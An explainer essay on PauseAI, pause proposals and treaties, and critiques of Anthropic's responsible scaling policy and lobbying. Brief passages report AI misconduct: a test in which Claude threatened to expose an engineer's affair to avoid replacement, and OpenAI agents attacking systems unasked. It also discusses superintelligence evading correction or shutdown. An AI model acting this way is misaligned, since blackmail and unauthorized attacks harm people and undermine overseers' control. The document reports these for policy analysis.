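# PauseAI and the case against any AI lab at the frontier, however safety-minded

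## Who are the pause advocates, and what do they ask for?

PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems until researchers know how to build them safely. Joep Meindertsma founded it in the Netherlands in 2023. The pause advocates are PauseAI and the other organisations and writers who make much the same demand. They hold that no company should be building more powerful general AI now, even one founded to do the work carefully.

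Pause advocates are concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist or are in training at a given time. A frontier lab is a company that trains them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. To train a model, a lab runs an enormous amount of computation over text and other data, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. Engineers do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, and they have only a limited ability to work it out by examining the numbers. Supervisors can usually catch and correct the mistakes of a system that is less capable than they are. The advocates fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. If such a system pursued aims its makers had not intended, it might foresee and work around their attempts to correct it or switch it off, and people might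 not get a second try. Researchers call the task of giving AI the intended aims the alignment problem.

PauseAI's *FAQ* reports that AI safety researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as human extinction, at anywhere from 2% to 97%, with an average of 30%. For AI researchers in general, it gives a mean of about 14% and a median of 5%. PauseAI warns that selection probably pushes the first group's figures up and the second group's down. These estimates are better evidence of disagreement among researchers than of the size of the risk, but even 5% is high for a technology that companies are selling. PauseAI does not regard GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as a threat to human survival. It worries that if labs keep building stronger systems, they will eventually build one that is.

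Some people who share this fear run frontier labs. Sam Altman wrote about existential risk from AI on a private blog in 2015, before co-founding OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, a safety-focused lab, in 2021, and the company says it competes to reduce AI's dangers. Its defenders think the world is better off with careful developers at the frontier, but pause advocates see a careful developer as one more competitor in a race that should stop.

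### The 2023 letter and the demands that followed

The movement takes its name from an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), drafted by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014. The signatories asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The signatories also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training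 future systems, and replied that the point had come.

The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Within days, the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, and the total later reached 31,810. Somebody leaked the letter before its planned release, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed to the early list of signatories. Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, confirmed his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

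Nobody had an agreed measure of "more powerful than GPT-4", so the institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in. It also conceded that the coordination it wanted would take longer than six months, so the halt makes sense only as a way of starting a negotiation. The institute believed that the labs would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to keep training, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. On that view, every lab already accepts that the danger is real but lacks assurance that the others would pause too.

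Silicon Valley did not heed the call, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind went on to train models stronger than GPT-4, and Elon Musk, one of the signatories, announced a new frontier lab, xAI, that July. In September 2026, Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, voiced support for a slowdown, according to IBTimes UK's *Chris Murphy Says AI Industry 'Can't' Protect Americans* (2026). Chris Murphy, a US senator, answered within days that the industry could not be the one to protect the public.

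In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute changed its demand, launching a statement that called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would lift only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and once the public strongly supported going ahead. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) lists the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck among the first signatories. More than 134,000 people have now signed.

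The statement is tougher than the 2023 letter because it calls for a ban with no end date, which only evidence and public consent can lift, instead of a six-month pause. It is also milder, because it applies to superintelligence rather than to anything more powerful than GPT-4, so a person can sign it without wanting to stop any model now on sale. That probably helps explain how such an odd coalition came together. The higher threshold also leaves open the hardest practical question, which is how far short of superintelligence training has to stop.

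During 2026 the institute turned to a more immediate concern, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own more capable successors. When world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in September, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the talk of pacing and coordination on the institute's behalf and asked for practical solutions. Four days later its policy director, Brakel (2026), responded to a joint statement by heads of state with *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. On 18 November the institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which singled out the company best known for its concern with safety, whereas the 2023 letter had addressed all labs.

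### PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI

Meindertsma put a job on hold in May 2023 to start PauseAI in Utrecht. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Only a handful of people took part. Until December 2025, the group was a network of volunteers who met on Discord, and around twenty people helped steer it. A small paid team now runs the organisation under Maxime Fournes, who spent about ten years working in deep learning, and Meindertsma chairs the board.

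da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, put the group's total spending since 2023 at under $600,000 and its reach at more than 15 countries. They wrote the post in mid-2026 as an appeal for money, with four months of funding left, and a reader should discount its claims about the movement's likely effect accordingly. The account of how PauseAI works is easier to check. Under the charter of PauseAI Global (2026), it is a federation: informal local groups and formally recognised chapters share a mission and a message but run their own campaigns. The centre holds the brand and can withdraw it from a chapter that strays. PauseAI protests and lobbies in order to give politicians a body of voters who care about the issue, and it leaves most of the drafting of policy to others.

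PauseAI US is a separate organisation, which da Rui and Fournes describe as "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". Its founder and executive director, Holly Elmore, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank before turning to protest (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). However, the global group's website still lists Elmore among the heads of its national chapters. It is safest to attribute Elmore's statements to Elmore or PauseAI US, and not to read them as the federation's policy.

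Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, both formerly involved in PauseAI, launched a third group with different tactics, Stop AI, in 2024. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman, explaining that the two had pushed for illegal civil disobedience, which PauseAI rules out. Stop AI directed its actions mainly at OpenAI, and Reichstadter also held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. The group says it removed both founders in 2025 and has always been nonviolent. The similar names caused problems for all the groups in April 2026, after a man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home. The suspect had posted on PauseAI's public Discord server and on Stop AI's forum. Both groups condemned the attack and said the man had never been a member.

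The Future of Life Institute, which was behind the 2023 letter, is PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman. Both organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement in favour of keeping humans in charge of AI, but they ask for different things. PauseAI wants to stop the training of frontier models well before superintelligence is in sight, and has published a plan for doing so.

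### What the treaty would do

The plan starts with what must stop. In the October 2024 version, PauseAI (2024) proposed to forbid the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety "can be guaranteed". A model would count as more powerful if it met any one of three tests:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts;
- its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations;
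- its developers expect its abilities to exceed GPT-4's.

In February 2025 PauseAI (2025) replaced the last test with a score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. The ban would not cover narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images.

These thresholds are outdated. GPT-4 scored roughly 86% on MMLU in 2023, and much smaller models have since matched it. PauseAI also wants developers to seek approval for any new training run above a certain size, and gives one billion parameters as an example. That is smaller than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Taken literally, the example would require many harmless projects to seek approval from an international regulator, which is hard to reconcile with the FAQ's assurance that most future AI models would remain legal. A treaty could still use thresholds, but to be workable it would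 need different numbers and a procedure for revising them.

PauseAI wants leaders to negotiate a treaty at a summit. In 2024 it wanted every member of the United Nations to sign. A year later, after three AI summits had produced nothing binding, it asked for a new, fast treaty-making process that would involve both the United States and China and whose result no single country could block. It still wanted all countries to support the result. PauseAI has not explained how a process without vetoes could bind a major power that refuses to join.

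An international agency would administer the treaty, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. In the April 2026 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2026) calls it the AI Safety Agency. The agency would decide whether a large training run could begin, and would oversee the run. Before a model was released, independent testers would try to make it behave dangerously, and the agency would approve the release only if they found no dangerous capabilities.

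Verifying a pause would depend on monitoring hardware, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and a large data centre uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. PauseAI therefore proposes to track chips and their locations, monitor energy use, and inspect data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Rewarding whistleblowers and scrutinising financial flows would help to catch what inspectors missed. PauseAI acknowledges that this plan is vulnerable because training keeps getting cheaper. If a dangerous model could one day be trained on consumer hardware, tracking chips in data centres would no longer be enough. To address this, PauseAI proposes limiting the publication of more efficient training methods and, if necessary, limiting progress in computer hardware itself. Those measures would affect much more of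 ordinary science and industry than a ban that applies to only a few companies.

The pause would end when developers know how to build such systems safely and can keep them under democratic control. PauseAI gives no test for either condition. It allows that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, and says that in that case nobody should ever train these systems. Under the 2026 version, a sufficiently large coalition of countries could veto the deployment of even a demonstrably safe superhuman system, including the instructions and values its makers had given it. In its charter, which sounds milder, PauseAI Global asks for a pause until binding international safety standards are in place, and denies wanting a permanent stop. PauseAI has not settled whether the ban would lift once lawmakers adopt standards, which they could do within a few years, or only once safety is guaranteed, which might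 never happen.

### Global, unilateral and conditional pauses

Suppose an American company and a Chinese company are each about to train a model far larger than any before. In a global pause, both governments sign a treaty, inspectors visit both data centres, and neither company starts training. In a unilateral pause, the American company stops while the Chinese company trains its model. In a conditional pause, both companies continue for now but agree to stop if a stated event occurs, such as a model failing a test for dangerous abilities. A single company can also make a conditional promise. For example, the American company might pledge to stop as soon as inspectors confirm that the Chinese company has stopped.

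PauseAI asks for a global pause. The case for a conditional pause is mainly political. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggests that governments commit now but halt unsafe training only once a loss of control came too close, so that nobody would give up the benefits of AI years before the danger arrived. PauseAI replies that people have often underestimated the pace of AI progress, and that tests of a model's abilities are not enough on their own. The disagreement is about whether anyone would recognise the trigger for a halt in time. A conditional treaty is easier to sign, but it depends much more on the quality of the tests.

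PauseAI's position on unilateral pauses, or at least its wording, has shifted. In both the 2024 and 2025 versions of its proposal, it wrote that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", and named the United States and California. Both versions also say that no country or company will hold back for long while others press on. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* says this is because a developer keeps most of the gains from building AI while the whole world shares the risk, and because a less cooperative country may get there first if one stops. By mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes were calling a unilateral pause "no long-term answer" and saying that they were asking for a binding treaty and "never a unilateral pause".

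Opponents often confuse a mutual pause with a unilateral one. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a mutual, enforceable agreement with China and an opponent keeps attacking a plan for America to stop alone. The satire fairly represents what PauseAI asks for now, though its 2025 proposal made the confusion somewhat understandable. The treaty does not exist yet. PauseAI and the labs agree that one company's withdrawal would not end the race, and the labs treat this as a reason to stay in it.

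## Does a more careful competitor make the race less dangerous?

Anthropic gave its reasons for competing in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay it published two weeks before the pause letter. The company and Amodei have added to the case since. It has four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. Researchers need frontier models to work out how to make powerful AI safe.
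3. A careful lab at the frontier displaces a careless one.
4. The careful lab's practices spread to its rivals. Amodei calls this the race to the top.

The 2023 essay is mostly about the forecast and the research. In *Anthropic*, a page of reading notes on the essay, Matuschak objected that the company had not discussed anyone's incentives or explained how its work would affect other labs. Elmore's 2026 reply, *Anthropic delenda est*, is much more hostile. Elmore describes the company as "if not the most evil AI company, the most insidious AI company", and the title adapts the Roman senator Cato's call for the destruction of Carthage.

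### The forecast and the research

Anthropic based its forecast on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them on more data with more computation. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and Anthropic thought progress would probably continue. It wrote that it might have preferred a transition lasting centuries, but that it had to prepare for the outcome it expected.

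Pause advocates object that this forecast assumes nobody intervenes. Computation grows because investors pay for it, and governments can restrict what they pay for. Karpf, who is outside the movement, also argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. The forecasters also helped bring about what they forecast, since members of Anthropic's founding team worked out scaling laws in 2019 and then led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI.

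Defenders can accept all this and still reply that one company's absence would not stop the others. Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* goes further and calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and because AI promises great benefits. Yet Anthropic had written in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that a verified pause was not necessarily impossible in principle, and had cited nuclear arms treaties as a precedent, though these took decades to build. Whether governments can agree on a pause is a political question that scaling laws do not help answer.

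The argument that safety research needs large models is harder to dismiss. Anthropic argued that the worst dangers may appear only in systems near human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that nobody can show large models are dangerous without having one to test. Renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers need to retrain a model and examine its internals.

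Strong models can also do some safety research themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents running on its Claude model studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost roughly $18,000. However, humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

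Elmore thinks the emphasis on experiment gave idealistic recruits permission to spend their time making models more capable. A milder objection is that researchers could study existing models before anyone trains stronger ones. Amodei made this easier to argue in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into alignment. In the same passage, he dismisses the 2023 pause because models were then too weak to teach anyone much, and compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If so, the signatories of 2023 asked too early, but researchers now have plenty to study without another generation. Defenders can answer that stronger models may bring new dangers that only stronger models will reveal. But the same will be true of every later generation, so this answer doesn't help anyone decide when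 to stop.

### Selective counterfactuals

The two sides disagree most about what would happen if Anthropic did not compete. The counterfactual argument is that a careful lab's work does little harm because less careful labs would otherwise do the same work. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), saying that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet.

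Elmore accuses Amodei of using "selective counterfactuals", meaning that he compares Anthropic with worse builders and ignores what the company could do to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. On this view, he should compare Anthropic with what the same people, money and reputation could achieve by working for a ban. Elmore has a point, since a lab can be better than its rivals and still not be the best use of its founders' influence. But the argument proves less than Elmore wants, because a ban might fail even with Anthropic's full support.

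A careful lab can also join the race without displacing anyone. Anthropic knew this early on. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but began deploying it only once the gap with other companies' public models had narrowed. In 2023 it wrote that it did not wish to advance the rate of progress in capabilities. In *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum claims that Anthropic's leaders had gone further, giving early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models, and that it abandoned this with Claude 3 Opus. In September 2026, Karpf described Anthropic as winning the race.

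Amodei says a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that rivals then race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that this is a bad trade if even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate. Amodei also accepts that a lab can influence its rivals from second place, though less strongly. This weakens the case for Anthropic to lead, but not the case for it to exist. Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, but says that at other times it does not.

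Elmore applies the same reasoning to campaigning. People ask why PauseAI US attacks Anthropic when there are worse companies. If campaigners spared Anthropic and managed to bring down xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic would win the race with their help. Someone who trusted Anthropic might welcome that result, but Elmore would not, because nobody yet knows that superintelligence can be built safely and the public has not consented to the attempt. Even a partial victory could help Anthropic, since customers and staff who leave a disgraced lab may move to the one that campaigners have spared.

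The essay is weakest on motives. Elmore alleges that Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, a colleague at Anthropic, planned from the beginning to win favour with US national security agencies and then dominate the world with a superintelligent Claude. Elmore calls this a "pivotal act", the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's term for using superintelligence to stop everyone else from building it. Elmore presents the plan as an inference and cites no document. Amodei's published essays support a milder reading, in which Amodei wants to keep democracies ahead, maintain restrictions on exports to China, and coordinate with China on safety.

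### An example with invented numbers

Nobody has measured the probabilities involved, but invented numbers can show how they combine. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if a careless lab reaches superintelligence first and 20% if a careful lab does. Suppose also that the careful lab would win one time in three if it competed, and that an enforced pause would remove the risk.

Without the careful lab, governments have a 20% chance of enforcing a pause. In the other 80% of cases a careless lab wins, so the total risk is 0.80 × 30% = 24%.

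With the careful lab in the race, the risk if there is no pause falls to (1/3 × 20%) + (2/3 × 30%), or about 26.7%. But if the lab's presence also reassures politicians and cuts the chance of a pause to 10%, the total risk is 0.90 × 26.7%, or 24%, the same as it was without the lab.

The lab becomes harmful if it reduces the chance of a pause by a larger amount. If that chance falls from 20% to 5%, the total risk rises to 25.3%, whereas if it stays at 20%, the lab lowers the total to 21.3%. The starting chance of a pause matters just as much. On these numbers, if it were below 11%, the lab's entry would reduce the total risk even if it made a pause impossible. People therefore have good reason to favour a careful lab if they think governments will never agree on a pause, and to worry about one if they think a pause is achievable.

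The model leaves out the possibility that an extra competitor may bring superintelligence sooner and leave everyone less time to prepare. If that raised both risks by a tenth, to 33% and 22%, the total risk with the lab and a 10% chance of a pause would be 26.4%. The model also leaves out safety research, which lowers the risk because a careless lab can use what a careful one publishes. If shared research cut the careless lab's risk from 30% to 27%, with no speed-up, the total would be 22.2%. A lab could also make a pause more likely. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that if safety proved unsolvable, its role would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm. Governments might take such a warning more seriously from a company that stood to lose by it.

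### Did rivals copy the responsible scaling policy?

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, first published in September 2023, is the best available test of the race to the top. It committed Anthropic to having stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a given level of dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons.

Other AI companies followed Anthropic's lead on safety policy, at least in form. Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies later installed similar filters to block bioweapons requests. The timing supports the claim that Anthropic influenced them. But Anthropic had outside help with the idea. *Responsible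 Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who worked on the policy, recounts how the author and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, developed and pitched the idea in 2023. An outside group can therefore devise good practices, though it may need a lab willing to adopt them first.

Amodei describes another way for practices to spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Amodei offers no figures, so the strength of the effect is hard to judge.

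Copying helps only while the original remains worth copying. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times, as its own changelog shows:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three; more flexible tests and safeguards; a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more commitment to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
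| 2.2 | May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders no longer among the threats that the "ASL-3" security standard must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A complete rewrite, with separate plans for Anthropic and recommendations for the industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A clearer threshold for automated AI research; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request outside reviews and approve reviewers |
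| 3.3 | May 2026 | A revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | A further revision of the automated research threshold; unredacted risk reports for at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy matters most. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, Anthropic kept its most ambitious standards only as recommendations for the whole industry and said it could not commit to following them unilaterally. It explained that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible.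 The think tank RAND, for example, had described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own fall short. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or that AI was dramatically speeding up AI progress. Neither promise applies to a close race against a careless rival, the situation pause advocates fear most, where Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

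Elmore writes that Anthropic dropped its safety commitments "TWICE" because it wanted to violate them, without identifying the two occasions. The changelog contains at least two clear cases, the March 2025 decision to stop defining the next level's tests in advance and the 2026 rewrite. The May 2025 change could count as a third. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it first put the standard into effect, explaining that the threats in question did not justify defending against insiders.

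The motive is harder to establish. In its public log, Anthropic (2026) admits to some lapses under the first version, which it judged to pose minimal risk. One round of tests finished three days late, and the company then lengthened the interval between tests. In 2026 it changed the rules before reaching the levels at which they would have been hardest to keep. GovAI's analysts thought it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep promises the company would not follow, though they worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But Anthropic had originally promised not to train a model if adequate safeguards were impossible. It changed its strategy and dropped that promise because it no longer thought stopping alone would make the world safer.

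### Would the labs stop?

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and internal systems, and warned that recursive self-improvement could arrive sooner than most institutions were ready for. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause. It wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause", provided that the other leading developers did the same and a system existed to check that they had.

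Anthropic's statement was weaker than some of the coverage suggested. Fortune (2026) described the company as urging an industry-wide pause while it prepared to go public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also highlighted a reported share-sale filing a few days earlier. The timing is a reason for caution but does not show that the warning was insincere. The wording matters more, because Anthropic stated an expectation, not a commitment, and made it conditional on a verification system that does not exist. Still, the statement is close to a conditional pause. Elmore reports being told that Anthropic could not agree to one because it would be "anti-competitive". Amodei acknowledges that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support.

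Pressure also came from inside the labs. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that in July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary. The Times of Israel reports in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* that in September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

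A few days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which cites the growing role of AI in building AI and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting training.

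Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call to slow AI development the same day. The Business Times noted in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) that it was unclear how far the companies would go in limiting themselves. A defender can see this as the race to the top, since the heads of two rival labs endorsed a proposal from the most safety-minded lab. Karpf thinks Amodei is right about the danger of a commercial race, but asks why the industry should police itself at all.

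The first concrete limits came on 30 November. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic also postponed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Unlike this delay, the training halt described in posts from spring 2026 is fictional.

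The wait Anthropic has adopted is also short. Amodei wants the law to require one of 60 to 90 days, which is several times longer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compared the September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the November offer, Häggström changed the reduced speed from 50 km/h to 85.

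Anthropic's case against stopping entirely is that a pause by one lab would do little except change who leads the race. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's admission that a leader speeds up the whole field, which implies that a leader that stopped would slow the field down, at least until rivals caught up. Anthropic would lose its influence and its access to the newest models, so the value of stopping alone depends on whether others would respond. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks they might. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, before any international deal, to buy time and show China that the offer is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have development resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

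Amodei does give one reason Anthropic would stop that does not depend on rivals: coming to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In 2023 the company warned that the signs of such a situation might be sudden and hard to spot, and that it should act as though it might be in one until it had enough evidence otherwise. Its promise to stop therefore depends on recognising the danger in time, using tests that it conceded in February could not always show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

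## Does a safety-focused lab help or hinder regulation?

In the example with invented numbers, a careful lab did no good overall once its presence halved the chance of an enforced pause. Pause advocates argue that real safety-focused labs also make a pause less likely, because they make the industry look respectable, lobby against laws that would restrain them, and hire people who would otherwise campaign for a pause.

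### Moral cover

Elmore argues that a self-declared "good guy" among AI developers protects all the others. She thinks many people feel they can't oppose an industry unless every part of it is bad, so one company with a reputation for care makes them hesitate, however reckless its rivals are. Critics call this safetywashing (by analogy with greenwashing), which means using safety language or research to make dangerous AI development look acceptable.

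Any company that talks about safety, even sincerely, can easily be accused of weakening support for regulation. A survey experiment could test this by describing a careful lab to half of the respondents and checking whether they became less supportive of strict laws than the other half. A legislator might also admit to dropping a binding rule because companies already had voluntary ones. Elmore cites no such survey or admission.

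Evidence that a lab's reassurances were false would also support the charge, and Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, has collected some. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints some of its directors, but the company's agreement with investors is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether those directors could dismiss Amodei. Samin also found no sign that one of them, the Netflix founder Reed Hastings, cares much about catastrophic risk from AI. More seriously, Anthropic restricted the people best placed to question its judgement on safety, which it asks the public to trust. It asked some departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that they had agreed to this. It stopped in July 2024, after a critic exposed the practice. A co-founder said that some of the agreements had been unclear on secrecy, but the researcher Neel Nanda, who had signed one,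 said that his was explicit.

Any moral cover Anthropic provides has not stopped voters from wanting regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says they "overwhelmingly" want it, and in October 2026 the Democratic nominee for a Senate seat in Michigan called for a ban on superintelligent AI. Demand might have been stronger without Anthropic. But if moral cover matters, it probably matters most among people who know the company well and like its staff.

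Defenders reply that a lab's own warnings make the danger credible to lawmakers. In one exercise, Anthropic had Claude play an assistant at a fictional company that planned to replace it, and the model threatened to expose an engineer's affair. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team saying the point was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". Outsiders could run a similar test on a model they pay to use, though fewer officials might listen to them.

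A lab's warnings about AI can also make lawmakers suspicious. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that some members of Congress think Anthropic is using safety to shut out competitors. Lawmakers who believe this may take the danger less seriously because Anthropic is warning about it.

### State bills

Elmore's second charge is that Anthropic gets credit for weak statements in favour of regulation while its lobbyists privately push for much the same things as other AI companies. She produces no document as evidence of the private lobbying, which is harder to check than the company's public statements.

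California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, and the state could have sued them for failing to do so, even before anyone was harmed. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that developers would not need a licence.

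In July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as it stood, and promised support only if legislators made all the changes it wanted. The following month they made some of them:

| What Anthropic asked for in July | Outcome, as Anthropic described it in August |
|---|---|
| Lawsuits before any harm only over missing, ignored or misrepresented protocols, or an imminent catastrophe | Much narrower powers to sue, though the attorney general could still seek court orders |
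| Liability after a catastrophe to depend partly on the quality of the developer's protocol | Included |
| No new Frontier Model Division to set standards | Division dropped, some powers moved to another agency |
| No duty on cloud providers to check their customers' identities | Not addressed |
| Narrower protection for whistleblowers | Not addressed |
| 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of 72 hours | Not addressed |

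Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter on 21 August that the benefits of SB 1047 "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. Amodei, who signed the letter, did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. The subject line gave only the bill's number and author, whereas Anthropic's July letter was headed "SUPPORT IF AMENDED". Samin says that officials in Sacramento sort letters by the position in the subject line, so the August letter would not have counted as support. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

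Elmore is right that Anthropic never formally supported SB 1047. Anthropic had not broken its promise, since legislators had not made every change. It was also more helpful than its rivals. Google and Meta had written to Wiener with concerns, and OpenAI wanted federal regulation instead, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Samin accepts that the August letter was better than silence.

Pause advocates care more about the changes themselves than about the subject line. Anthropic wanted the law to deter catastrophes mainly by holding companies liable afterwards, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked and the state might enforce the wrong ones. Liability can deter carelessness that leads to a cyberattack, but it is much less useful against the outcome the advocates fear most, humanity losing control of a superintelligence, because no court could award damages afterwards.

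Samin also alleges that Anthropic privately tried to kill the bill, and that it opposed the identity checks for the sake of Amazon, its investor and cloud provider. Anthropic's July letter confirms that it opposed the checks, arguing that they duplicated federal rules. Samin infers the motive and relies on unnamed sources for much of the account of private lobbying.

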